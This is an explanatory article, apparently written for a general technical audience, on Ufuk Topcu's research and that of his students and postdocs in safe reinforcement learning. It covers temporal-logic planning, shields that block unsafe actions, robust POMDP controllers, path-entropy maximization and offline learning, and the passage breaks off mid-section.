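# Ufuk Topcu's influence on safe reinforcement learning through his students, postdocs and research community

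## Ufuk Topcu and the three fields he works between

Ufuk Topcu is a professor of aerospace engineering at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin). He works on autonomous systems, such as robots, drones and self-driving cars, and on designing them with proofs of how they will behave. His work draws on three fields. Control theory is the study of how to steer a physical system by feedback. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, or for building one that does. Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error to choose actions that earn high total reward. Safe reinforcement learning, which aims for learning systems that avoid serious harm during and after training, uses ideas from all three.

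Topcu finished a PhD in mechanical engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2008 (UT Austin department profile, *Ufuk Topcu*). He then held research positions at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of Pennsylvania before joining UT Austin as an assistant professor in fall 2015 (IEEE Control Systems Society biography, *Ufuk Topcu*). The society, a professional organization for control engineers, gave him its Antonio Ruberti Young Researcher Prize in 2020, and he became a Fellow of its parent body, the IEEE, in 2024.

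He directs the Autonomous Systems Group at UT Austin, which also lists him as director of its Center for Autonomy. The group's member page, UT Austin's *Autonomous Systems Group*, lists seventeen graduate students and six postdoctoral researchers. The students come from aerospace engineering, electrical and computer engineering, computer science and computational science, an unusual spread for a group whose head is in an aerospace department.

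### One robot, three ways of steering it

Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a warehouse floor to a charging station, its goal, and must never hit a wall.

A control engineer would start from equations for how the robot moves and design a feedback rule that keeps it on a planned path. The engineer can then prove stability, meaning that if a bump knocks the robot slightly off the path, it comes back. The classic tool for such proofs is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that shrinks as the system settles. Topcu began in control theory, and Topcu and Packard (2009), in *Local robust performance analysis for nonlinear dynamical systems*, used such functions to bound how strongly a system can amplify a disturbance, even when the engineer does not know some of its parameters exactly.

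Control theory traditionally lacks a rich way to state a task. "Return to the path" is a stability property, but most of what people want robots to do is not, such as "Go to the charger, but if someone calls you, go to the loading dock first."

Formal methods start from the task. The requirement a system must meet is its specification, and engineers in this field usually write it in temporal logic, a language for requirements over time. The common version, linear temporal logic, takes simple true-or-false statements such as "the robot has crashed" and combines them with "and", "or" and "not", plus operators about time. The operator G means "always" and F means "eventually". The robot's specification has two parts:

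- G(not crash). Read aloud: "always, from now on, the robot has not crashed."
- F(goal). Read aloud: "eventually, now or at some later moment, the robot is at the goal."

A single collision breaks G(not crash) at an identifiable moment. No finite stretch of driving breaks F(goal), because the formula sets no deadline and the robot might still arrive later. Formulas like the first are safety properties ("bad things never happen"), and those like the second are liveness properties ("good things eventually happen"). The operators also nest. GF(goal) means the robot keeps returning to the charger forever, and G(call → F(dock)) means every call is eventually followed by a visit to the dock.

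An engineer with a specification can use verification to check an existing design against it, or synthesis to compute a design that satisfies it. Testing alone is a weak substitute because a simulation can easily miss bugs that appear only under particular conditions. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023), a survey that Topcu co-wrote, describes such a bug in a self-driving car. The car had a path planner, a safety system that braked hard when the car strayed too far from its path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. Each part was simple and worked on its own. On a sharp turn into traffic, however, the limited steering pushed the car off its path towards a concrete barrier. The safety system then braked, which lowered the speed and tightened the steering limit further, so the car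 could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection.

The same survey acknowledges that the whole approach has a weak point, because a proof covers only the model of the system and can't establish anything with certainty about the physical machine. If the model leaves out a wet floor, for example, the guarantee doesn't cover what the machine does on one.

Reinforcement learning helps with that, since a learner doesn't need a full model beforehand. The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states (where the robot is), a set of actions (which way to drive), a probability P(s, a, s′) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward for each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. An RL algorithm tries actions, observes the resulting states and rewards,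 and gradually improves its policy without being told the probabilities.

The robot can maximize its expected reward and still crash. Suppose it has two routes to the goal. The short one runs along a wall and takes three moves, each with a 5% chance that the wheels slip and the robot hits the wall. The detour takes eight moves and carries no risk. The designer gives 10 points for reaching the goal, subtracts 1 point per move, and subtracts another 5 for a crash, which ends the run. The detour earns 10 − 8 = 2 points. The short route succeeds with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86, and earns about 5 points on average. A learner that maximizes expected reward will therefore take the short route and crash in roughly one run out of seven.

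Raising the penalty above about 26 points would make the detour score higher in this case, but the designer can only calculate that threshold by knowing the slip probability, which the learner was supposed to find out and can only learn by hitting the wall. Some RL algorithms are proven to converge on the best policy in a small MDP given enough experience, but these proofs concern the reward at the end of training and don't limit the number of collisions along the way.

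With temporal logic, the designer can require that the probability of ever crashing stay below 1%, instead of including the crash in the reward, and then look for the best policy that meets this requirement. This rules out the short route whatever the penalty for crashing. When the probabilities are known, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can solve the problem. When they are unknown, the designer has to combine the requirement with learning, which is much harder.

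Real robots also rarely know exactly where they are. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent gets only incomplete or noisy observations of the current state. If two aisles in the warehouse look identical to the robot's sensor, but the left turn leads to the charger in one and a wall in the other, the rule "when you see this, turn left" will be wrong in one of them. The robot has to remember something about how it got there, and the best choice may depend on everything it has observed so far.

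### Cutting up the floor and playing against the environment

The algorithms that compute a controller from a specification need a finite number of states, but a floor has infinitely many points. So engineers build an abstraction, a simplified model that keeps what matters for the specification. Here they could divide the floor into cells so that each statement in the formula is either true at every point in a cell or false at every point. For example, no cell would contain both wall and free floor.

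The cells must also fit the system's dynamics. In a 2009 conference paper, *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning for Dynamical Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray allowed a move from one cell to another only if, from every point in the starting cell, some permitted control input takes the system into the target cell without passing through a third. If this works from only part of a cell, their procedure splits the cell in two and tries again. As a result, the system, at least as its equations describe it, can carry out any plan made of allowed moves.

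The warehouse may also have a forklift that the robot can't control or predict. Reactive synthesis automatically computes a controller that meets a given specification whatever the modelled environment does. The usual method treats the problem as a two-player game against the forklift and finds the states from which the robot can win against every possible sequence of forklift moves. For F(goal), the algorithm starts with the goal states and repeatedly adds every state from which the robot can answer any forklift move with one that leads into the set, until there are no more states to add. The final set contains exactly the states from which the robot can force its way to the goal, and the order in which states joined the set gives the strategy.

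Sometimes no strategy exists. If the forklift can park in the only doorway forever, the robot can't both avoid a collision and reach the charger. The designer then has to add an assumption, for example that the doorway always eventually clears again, and the specification becomes "if the assumption holds, then the robot behaves correctly". According to the 2009 paper, such a formula counts as satisfied whenever the assumption is false, so if a driver leaves the forklift in the doorway for good, the guarantee no longer protects the robot's behavior, and nothing registers as an error.

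Reactive synthesis is also hard to scale to large systems. For arbitrary formulas in linear temporal logic, the computation can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. In 2006, Piterman and colleagues found a useful class of formulas for which the time grows only with the cube of the number of states. But the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so a system with ten variables that each take ten values may have 10¹⁰ states. Engineers call this state explosion, and it limited reactive synthesis to small examples.

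### Receding horizon temporal logic planning

At Caltech, Topcu worked on this problem with Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn and Richard Murray. The work is an early and clear example of Topcu combining two of his three fields, and the opening of the 2009 paper describes it as one that "bridges the advances in computer science and control". *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning* (Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray, 2012) is the fuller journal version.

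They borrowed the receding horizon from control. A receding-horizon controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan, checks where the system has ended up, and plans again. Control engineers had used this method for years to make large optimisation problems manageable. Using it with temporal logic is riskier, because a robot that looks only a few cells ahead can drive into a dead end. Some extra structure is needed to guarantee that the short plans together satisfy the whole specification.

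The three authors supplied it in the following way. First, sort the states into groups W₀, W₁, …, W_M by distance from the goal, with W₀ holding the goal itself. Next, for each group Wᵢ, choose a group nearer the goal as its intermediate target. Then find a condition Φ, the invariant, that must hold at all times and that keeps the robot out of positions from which the next short problem would have no solution. Each short problem now has its own specification:

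(start in Wᵢ, and Φ, and the environment assumption) → (G(Φ), and safety, and F(intermediate target))

If the robot starts in this group with the invariant true and the environment behaves as assumed, the robot keeps the invariant true, never breaks the safety rules, and eventually reaches the nearer group.

A short proof shows that the pieces together solve the whole problem. Every piece includes the safety rules, so the robot obeys them throughout. Every piece ends strictly closer to the goal, and there are only finitely many groups, so the robot must reach W₀. The invariant still holds when one piece ends, so the next starts from a position where it can be solved. The proof assumes that the synthesis tool has already found a solution for each short problem.

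Solving a series of short problems can take far less computation than solving one large one. In the 2023 survey, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe the journal paper's example of a car in a small road network of 282 cells, where an obstacle might block any cell. The car had to keep visiting two marked cells, avoid collisions, stay in the right lane unless something blocked it, and wait for intersections to clear. As a single problem, the example has on the order of 10⁸⁷ states. With a horizon of two steps, no short problem had more than 4,608 states, and an ordinary laptop solved each in about 1.5 seconds. The invariant was roughly that obstacles never surround the car, and that if the car has left its lane, an obstacle must be blocking that lane.

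The finished design combines both fields. A goal generator picks the sequence of intermediate targets, a planner computed by formal synthesis chooses the moves between cells, and a traditional continuous controller drives the car from one cell to the next. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues also added a mechanism for responding to failures when the real system doesn't match its model, since the proof alone won't cover every case.

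The method is incomplete, meaning that a task may be achievable even when no choice of groups, horizon and invariant makes every short problem solvable. Finding a good invariant also takes insight into the particular application. Some later work on these choices did not involve Topcu. Raman, Fält and colleagues, including Wongpiromsarn and Murray, studied the choice of horizon in *Online Horizon Selection in Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning* (2015). Wongpiromsarn was also the first author of the original papers, so Topcu shares the credit for the method.

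This method involves no learning. Topcu began working on reinforcement learning later, notably through shielding, in which a component computed from a specification blocks a learning agent's unsafe actions.

### The students and postdocs

Topcu did much of his later work with people he supervised, including the doctoral students Yagiz Savas, Mustafa Karabag, Murat Cubuktepe and Steven Carr, and the postdocs Zhe Xu and Nils Jansen. Any claim about his influence has to distinguish between the two groups, because a doctoral student usually learns to do research in the adviser's group, while a postdoc arrives with a doctorate and methods learned elsewhere.

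Cubuktepe started his PhD in aerospace engineering at Austin in the fall of 2015, the same term Topcu arrived. His speaker page on the conference video site Underline, *Murat Cubuktepe*, lists his main interests as the verification and synthesis of uncertain and partially observable probabilistic systems. Karabag received his doctorate in 2023 and has stayed in the group as a postdoctoral fellow. He, Cubuktepe and Carr co-wrote the 2023 survey with others. By 2020, Jansen had moved to Radboud University in the Netherlands. *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2020), which he still co-wrote with Topcu, studies POMDPs whose probabilities are themselves uncertain.

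## Shielding and the researchers who extended it

A shield sits between a learning agent and its environment and blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a safety violation. Engineers compute it from a specification and an abstraction of the environment before training starts, and the agent then learns within the limits it sets. Topcu and five coauthors wrote the paper that brought shields to reinforcement learning. The idea is older than that paper, and other groups have since changed the method a good deal.

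### Where shields came from

In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed attaching a small, automatically computed component to a finished system to correct its outputs whenever they would break a critical property. A complex system usually has only a few critical properties, which are fairly easy to write down, so computing a component that enforces only those is much easier than verifying the whole design. They tested the method, which did not involve learning, on two hardware benchmarks and a set of temporal logic patterns.

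Topcu wrote *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) with Min Wen and Rüdiger Ehlers. Their method starts from a permissive strategy, which offers several acceptable actions in a situation instead of one. Every choice it offers satisfies the specification, and reinforcement learning then finds the one that performs best, without knowing the performance measure beforehand. In 2016 Sebastian Junges, Nils Jansen, Topcu and two others used a similar framework for environments that involve chance.

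*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2018, brought the two lines of work together. Mohammed Alshiekh, Scott Niekum and Topcu were at UT Austin, Roderick Bloem and Bettina Könighofer at Graz University of Technology in Austria, and Ehlers at the University of Bremen in Germany. They write that they adopted the shield from the 2015 paper and built their own version for learning. Unlike the method of Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, they explain, theirs works with function approximation, which learners need when there are too many states to list in a table. They add that the computation needed to build a shield depends only on the specification and a rough model of the environment, so it doesn't grow with details of the system that don't matter for safety.

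### How to compute a shield

The algorithm uses the same kind of two-player game as reactive synthesis:

1. Write the specification as an automaton, a finite machine that reads what the agent observes and does at each time step. It enters an error state if the agent breaks the rule.
2. Write the abstraction as a second automaton that reads the same information. It must permit everything the real environment can do, and it may permit more.
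3. Combine the two into a game. A game state g records the current state of both automata. In each turn the environment picks an observation l, the agent answers with an action a, and the game moves to the state δ(g, l, a). The agent loses if the specification automaton reaches its error state.
4. Find the winning region W, the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing forever. To do this, start with all the safe states and repeatedly remove any state where some observation would leave the agent with no action that leads back into the set.

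While the agent runs, the shield keeps track of g and allows exactly the actions

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

This is stricter than checking whether the next state is safe. For example, W excludes states where a car speeding towards a cliff is still on solid ground but can no longer brake in time.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield is correct and interferes minimally. Correctness means that, as long as the environment stays within the abstraction, the agent never violates the specification and always has at least one action available. Minimum interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action creates a real chance of a violation whatever the agent does afterwards.

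A preemptive shield comes before the learning agent and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield comes after the agent and replaces its chosen action only if that action is unsafe, so it also works for an agent that has already been trained without a shield.

When the shield replaces an action in the second arrangement, the designer can either punish the agent for proposing that action or credit the proposed action with the reward that the replacement earned. Neither option guarantees that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions. The shield then picks the first safe one, and the agent can learn about several actions in a single step.

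A shielded environment is itself an MDP, so learning algorithms that provably converge on MDPs still converge. For this to hold, the learner generally has to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's, and the rule for replacing actions must not change over time.

### The water tank

The paper's running example is a hot water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way that the agent has to learn. The inflow valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second when open and none when closed, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, so the level, in whole litres, must stay between 1 and 99. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

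Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, 2 litres come in each second and nothing flows out, which adds 6 litres. Starting from 93 litres, the level reaches 99, which is just allowed, but starting from 94 it reaches 100, which is not. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

Once the agent closes the valve, it must stay closed for three seconds, during which the tank can lose up to 3 litres. A tank holding 4 litres would still have at least 1 left, but one holding 3 could run empty. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. A valve that has already been closed for three seconds can stay closed when the level is slightly below 4 litres, because opening it lets in at least as much water as flows out, so the level stops falling immediately.

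The game for this tank has 602 states, and the agent can win from most of them. A person can find both thresholds here with simple arithmetic, but the procedure also works for specifications where the safe actions are much harder to work out.

### The 2017 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings, and computing a shield took two seconds or less in each case where they give a time.

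- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls, staying too long on a bomb or, in a second grid, colliding with a moving opponent. Only unshielded robots ever received negative rewards, and shielded ones tended to learn faster. An unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions did not reach the best score. In the second grid, the only robot to find the best path was a shielded one that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections.
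- **A self-driving car.** A car with a neural-network learner had to drive clockwise around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training. With one, it never crashed and learned faster.
- **Seaquest.** In this Atari game, a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and the shield also stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The shielded agent never broke either rule, but its performance was the same as without the shield.
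- **The water tank.** Shielded and unshielded learners both found the best policy, and the shielded ones found it considerably sooner.

The Seaquest result helps distinguish the shield's safety guarantee from its effect on learning speed. The proof guarantees safety if the abstraction is correct, but nothing guarantees faster learning, although it often occurred in these experiments. The experimental conditions also favoured the shields. In the grid worlds the abstraction was an exact copy of the environment, and in Seaquest the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, while the agent had only the screen image.

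### Steven Carr's shields for agents that can't see everything

The 2017 shield requires everything relevant to safety to be observable. Topcu's student Steven Carr worked on the case where some of it is hidden. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022; AAAI 2023), by Carr, Junges, Jansen and Topcu, combined shields for POMDPs with modern deep reinforcement learning. The method for computing the shields came from earlier work by Junges, Jansen and Sanjit Seshia, so the paper mainly contributed a way to integrate them with learning and a large set of experiments.

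The shield keeps track of every state the agent might be in. After each action, it finds every state the agent could have reached from the current set, then removes those that don't fit the new observation. It allows an action only if the agent could still stay safe and reach its goal from every set that might result. For the warehouse robot that can't tell two aisles apart, the set might contain a position in each, so the shield blocks the left turn until the robot can tell which aisle it is in.

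None of this requires probabilities, because a transition with a 1% chance and one with a 90% chance count equally as possible. But the designer must know exactly which transitions are possible, unless the shield only has to avoid bad states and doesn't have to keep the goal reachable. In that case, the model can include transitions that never occur, but it can't leave out any that do.

The team tested the approach on six small grid-based tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps or escaping from a faster robot. They counted violations over 5,000 episodes for REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, with at most one violation per episode. The averages across the six tasks were:

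| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The unshielded agent broke the rules in about 63% of its training episodes. Giving the unshielded agent the set of possible states helped it learn but did not make it safe.

The last row suggests that an agent can learn safe habits from a shield and then mostly do without it, but a study from Graz gives reason for caution. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake. In most of their experiments, agents that had trained with a shield behaved less safely without it than agents that had never had one, even when the shield had penalized them for blocked actions. An agent that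 never experiences the consequences of a bad action has little reason to avoid it. Carr's gradual removal exposes the agent to some of those consequences, which may explain the difference, but the tasks were also different. Gradual removal still resulted in 5 violations, so anyone who needs the guarantee has to leave the shield on.

Carr and colleagues also report that a shield keeps the goal reachable but doesn't steer the agent towards it. When the task was to escape a faster robot, an agent acting at random reached the exit about 1% of the time without a shield and only 8% with one. The shield also barely improved learning in that task, because it rarely had anything to block.

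The larger problem is scale, because a POMDP with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of states to consider. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split the model into overlapping parts, compute a shield for each part, and allow only the actions that all of these shields permit. Each part includes the states just across its border, which are used to determine whether leaving the part is safe.

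On a maze with 257 states, splitting the shield cut the computation from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. On a pursuit task with 49,235 states, the computation of a single shield had not finished after 100,000 seconds, while the split version took 4,601. The authors claim they can handle environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than before. Their table supports a smaller figure, since the largest model they could shield in one piece had 10,368 states, about a fifth of the size of the pursuit task. They give no state count for one still larger task. The authors chose the splits by hand, mostly by dividing the grid into quadrants, and leave automatic splitting to future work.

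Others have divided shields between several agents. According to Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, Daniel Melcer and colleagues built shields for teams whose members can't communicate, and Astrid Horn Brorholt and colleagues computed a separate shield for each agent, assuming that the other agents keep to their own guarantees. Könighofer's online shielding addresses the scale problem differently, by checking only the decisions the agent is about to face. It works if the agent can wait when the check takes too long.

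### Allowing a little risk

The original shield blocks any action that could make a violation unavoidable, however unlikely that is. If a robot's wheels can slip on every route, it may block nearly every action. In 2020, after leaving Topcu's group, Jansen published work on probabilistic shields with Könighofer, Junges, Bloem and Alex Serban. These shields calculate the chance that an action leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps, and block the action if that chance is too high compared with that of the safest available option.

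This is practical, but small risks add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. The agent can take or avoid a 10% risk at each of the first two steps, and faces an unavoidable 10% risk at the third. A shield that lets the risk roughly double at any one step allows both avoidable risks, so the total chance of disaster can reach 27.1% (1 − 0.9³), although the agent could have kept it at 10%. In one of the paper's tests, on managing a device's power supply with a limit of 1%, a variant of the 2020 shield blocked nothing and the violation rate stayed at 47.9%.

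They also prove that no shield can fully solve this problem. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to room A or room B, each room has one safe action and one disastrous action, and the specification allows a 50% chance of disaster. A policy that takes the disastrous action only in A meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only in B. But when the agent is in A, the shield has no information about what it would have done in B. If the shield allows the disastrous action in both rooms, some agent will reach disaster every time, and if it forbids the action in either room, it blocks a policy that was within the limit. So for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can be both safe and minimally restrictive. At a limit of 0, the 2017 shield is both, and Heck and colleagues built their framework as an extension of it. Most of their new shields keep the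 safety guarantee but must sometimes block a policy that is within the limit. Another, the optimistic shield, never blocks such a policy but can let other policies exceed the limit. In the power-management test, one of the safe shields met the 1% limit while allowing 79% of the agent's actions.

### What if the model is wrong?

The main objection to shielding is that its safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If the designer of the water tank underestimates the inflow, the tank can overflow with the shield switched on. In the 2017 paper, the game counts any move outside the abstraction as a win for the agent, so the guarantee ends when such a move occurs. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable, since nobody can say which actions are unsafe without some knowledge of what actions do.

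I think the reply is right as far as it goes, but it leaves open how much knowledge a shield needs.

Carr's shields need only a list of the possible transitions, without their probabilities. Two papers from 2026 estimate those probabilities from data.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) sample the environment in a simulator to find, for each probability, a range that contains the true value with high confidence. Their shield guards against the worst case within those ranges. In their experiments, shields that used a single best estimate for each probability often missed the required safety level when data were limited, while the robust shields met it. The robust shields were also more cautious, so agents earned low rewards when samples were few. In one version of Pac-Man, no shield could meet the requirement until the team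 had collected more data.

Their shield also avoids the coin-toss problem by making the agent divide its remaining risk between the possible next states in advance. In that example, the agent would have to commit before the toss to being reckless in only one of the two states, A or B.

However, a transition that never occurs in 10,000 samples may be impossible or merely rare. The designer still has to know which transitions exist, or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

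*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues including Jansen, covers the case where there is no simulator to sample freely beforehand. The designer knows which transitions are possible, and the agent gathers data on their probabilities while it trains. By default, the method recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

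In one test, an agent collected rewards near a gravity well that could drag it in. The final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield, 4.5% with a shield computed from the true probabilities, and 3.9% with the adaptive shield. Average rewards were about 30, 20 and 8, respectively, so the adaptive shield's safety came with much lower reward. Violations also occurred during training because the agent's occasional random exploratory moves bypassed the shield. The team allowed this because a cautious early shield can keep the agent away from areas that are actually safe.

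A shield's effectiveness also depends on how far ahead it looks. In a test where one of two roads carried a risk spread over 100 steps, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes with a shield that looked 75 steps ahead, and in 0% with one that looked 100 steps ahead.

### Other routes to safe learning

Shielding is one of several ways to combine formal methods with reinforcement learning, and researchers outside Topcu's group developed some of the others independently. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer published one of these at the same 2018 conference as the shielding paper. They use a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that a model of a physical system satisfies its safety requirement, and they let the agent learn within the limits of that proof. Their logic describes continuous motion directly, so they don't have to convert it into a finite game. Könighofer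 and colleagues credit this line of research with the first work on verifiably safe learning for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions.

*It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), which extends shield synthesis to systems with timing constraints, cites a 2019 paper by Fulton and Platzer, who also worked on the problem of wrong models. In that paper, they prepare several proven models in advance and use data from the running system to choose between them. Könighofer and colleagues see a drawback in both papers, which is that people have to design the symbolic description of the environment by hand. Later work in this line trained a detector to find safety-critical objects in images.

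Mohammadhosein Hasanbeig, Alessandro Abate and Daniel Kroening use a different method called logically-constrained reinforcement learning, which underlies the tool *LCRL* (2022). They turn the temporal logic formula into a reward, so that the agent learns a policy with the highest possible chance of satisfying the formula. The agent can still violate the formula while learning, unless the designer also restricts its exploration.

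Control engineers have methods similar to shielding. In the simplex architecture, a switch transfers control from the learner to a simple, verified controller when the system is about to leave the region where that controller can keep it safe. Other methods use Lyapunov functions to keep a learner close to a policy already known to be safe. A shield usually interferes less than a simplex switch because the agent can still choose among all the safe actions. A shield can also enforce rules about sequences of events as well as about where the system may be.

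## Other research by his students and postdocs

A shield needs a written rule and a reliable model of what can happen in the environment. Topcu's students and postdocs also worked on cases where the model's numbers are imprecise, where nobody has written the rule, or where exploration is too dangerous.

### When the probabilities are only roughly known

A POMDP needs an exact number for every probability, but engineers often have only an estimate. For example, spacecraft operators differ in how often they respond to a warning in time, so no single number describes them all. Cubuktepe and colleagues let the designer give a range instead, such as 0.50 to 0.95, and look for a controller that meets its requirement whatever the true values within the ranges are.

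They search among finite-state controllers, which are policies with a small, fixed memory. After each observation, the controller picks an action and updates its memory. In the warehouse with two identical aisles, the robot could need only two memory states, one for each aisle it might have entered.

The worst-case problem is hard partly because a range contains infinitely many values, and the requirement has to hold for all of them. It is also non-convex. In a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, which makes such problems much easier to solve. Here the value of a state contains terms of the form

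(chance of choosing an action) × (chance of reaching the next state) × (value of the next state),

and the solver has to choose the first and last factors together. A product of two unknowns is not convex. For an ordinary MDP there is a way around this, because each state can have its own best action. In a POMDP, all states that look alike must share the same action probabilities.

The paper, which appeared at AAAI in 2021, replaces this problem with a series of linear programs, which are convex:

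1. Pair every state of the model with every memory state. A controller for this larger model needs no memory of its own.
2. Rewrite the infinitely many conditions as finitely many. Finding the worst probabilities within the ranges is itself a linear program, and a standard technique called duality turns "the worst case is good enough" into a short list of conditions without losing accuracy.
3. Start from a guessed policy and replace each product yz with the linear expression ŷz + ẑy − ŷẑ, where ŷ and ẑ are the current guesses. With guesses of 0.5 and 10, the expression gives 6.5 for 0.6 × 11, and the true answer is 6.6.
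4. Solve the linear program, but allow only limited changes, because the approximation gets worse further from the guess.
5. Check the new policy exactly, against the worst probabilities. If it has improved, keep it and allow larger changes in the next round. If not, go back and allow smaller ones.

The exact check in step 5 keeps the method from accepting a bad policy because of an approximation error. The loop can still get stuck at a locally optimal policy that misses the requirement, and the designer then has to restart it from another guess.

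In one case study, a spacecraft moved among 36 orbits that require no fuel and had to avoid other objects. The models had between 36,048 and 349,480 states. A controller with five memory states switched orbits 4 times, compared with 17 for a memoryless one, and its path was half as long. When the team computed policies from single probabilities and then tested them against the full ranges of probabilities, the chance of a close encounter rose by up to 60 percentage points. Computing robust policies took roughly ten times as long.

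The other case study was about avoiding a collision with an intruding aircraft, and its model had 476,009 states. The probability of finishing safely was between 0.76 and 0.997, depending on how predictable the intruder was. A controller computed for the most predictable intruder had a probability of only 0.55 against the least predictable one. An earlier method from some of the same researchers ran out of memory on this model, though it did about as well as the new method on small ones.

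As with Carr's shields, the designer must still know which transitions exist, since a range may not include zero unless the transition is impossible.

Several of these people have kept working on the problem together. In 2025 Maris Galesloot, Carr, Topcu, Jansen and others published a method that alternates between finding the worst probabilities for the current controller and training a recurrent neural network, which has a memory, to handle them. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites that work and another 2025 paper by Galesloot, Jansen and others on hidden-model POMDPs, where the agent faces one of several possible models without knowing which.

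### Many ways to finish one task

Planning methods usually return one good route. Yagiz Savas wanted a policy that varies its routes as much as possible and still completes the task, which helps a robot explore. In *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018), Savas, Melkior Ornik and colleagues, including Cubuktepe and Karabag, measure this variety by the entropy of the robot's paths:

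H = −Σ p(path) · log₂ p(path)

Suppose a robot can take two routes to the charger. If it always takes the first, the entropy of its choice is 0 bits. If it takes the first 90% of the time, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, and an even split gives the maximum of 1 bit.

Choosing evenly at every junction doesn't always maximize entropy. If the second route later forks in two, even choices give the three paths probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for an entropy of 1.5 bits. Taking the forking route two-thirds of the time makes all three paths equally likely and raises the entropy to about 1.58 bits.

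The maximum isn't always a finite number:

- **Finite.** The random choices eventually run out, as on a one-way map where every route ends at the charger.
- **Unbounded.** The robot can linger as long as it likes before moving on. If it leaves a waiting spot with probability δ at each step, the entropy is 2 bits for δ = 0.5, about 4.7 for δ = 0.1 and about 8.1 for δ = 0.01. But at δ = 0 it never leaves, only one path remains, and the entropy is 0. So for any policy there is always a better one.
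- **Infinite.** The robot can go on making random choices forever, for example by patrolling two rooms in random order. Any policy that keeps randomising reaches the maximum.

Savas and colleagues give an algorithm that quickly determines which case applies. To add the task, they translate its temporal logic formula into an automaton and combine it with the MDP. They then use the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state as the unknowns. This makes the problem convex, so a solver can find the best policy overall. In the unbounded case, the designer can cap the expected time to finish.

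In a grid world, they required the robot to reach a target and stay there, with probability 1, without entering forbidden cells. With a cap of 14 steps, the minimum, the robot took only the shortest paths. With a cap of 60, it spread out over much more of the grid and still always completed the task. The experiment assumes the designer already knows the environment's probabilities, and it doesn't test whether wider movement would help a learning agent learn faster.

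When a task never ends, many policies can have infinite total entropy, so total entropy can't be used to rank them. *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) instead maximises the entropy per step, again requiring the agent to carry out a temporal logic task with probability one.

In *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Savas, Hibbard and colleagues extended the method to robots that can't see their exact state. This makes the problem nonconvex, so they also used finite-state controllers and accepted locally optimal solutions. They could raise the entropy by adding memory states to the controller, given a suitable rule for updating its memory. Savas and Karabag have also studied how an agent can keep outside observers from working out what it is doing.

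### Learning from records instead of trial and error

When exploration could injure someone, an agent can instead learn from records of what others have already done, which is called offline reinforcement learning. A danger of this approach is trusting a new policy based on too little data. In *On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Karabag and Topcu (2023) work out how much data is enough.

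They analyse the simplest method, which is to count how often each action led from one state to another, treat those frequencies as the true probabilities, and compute how well the new policy would do in the resulting model.

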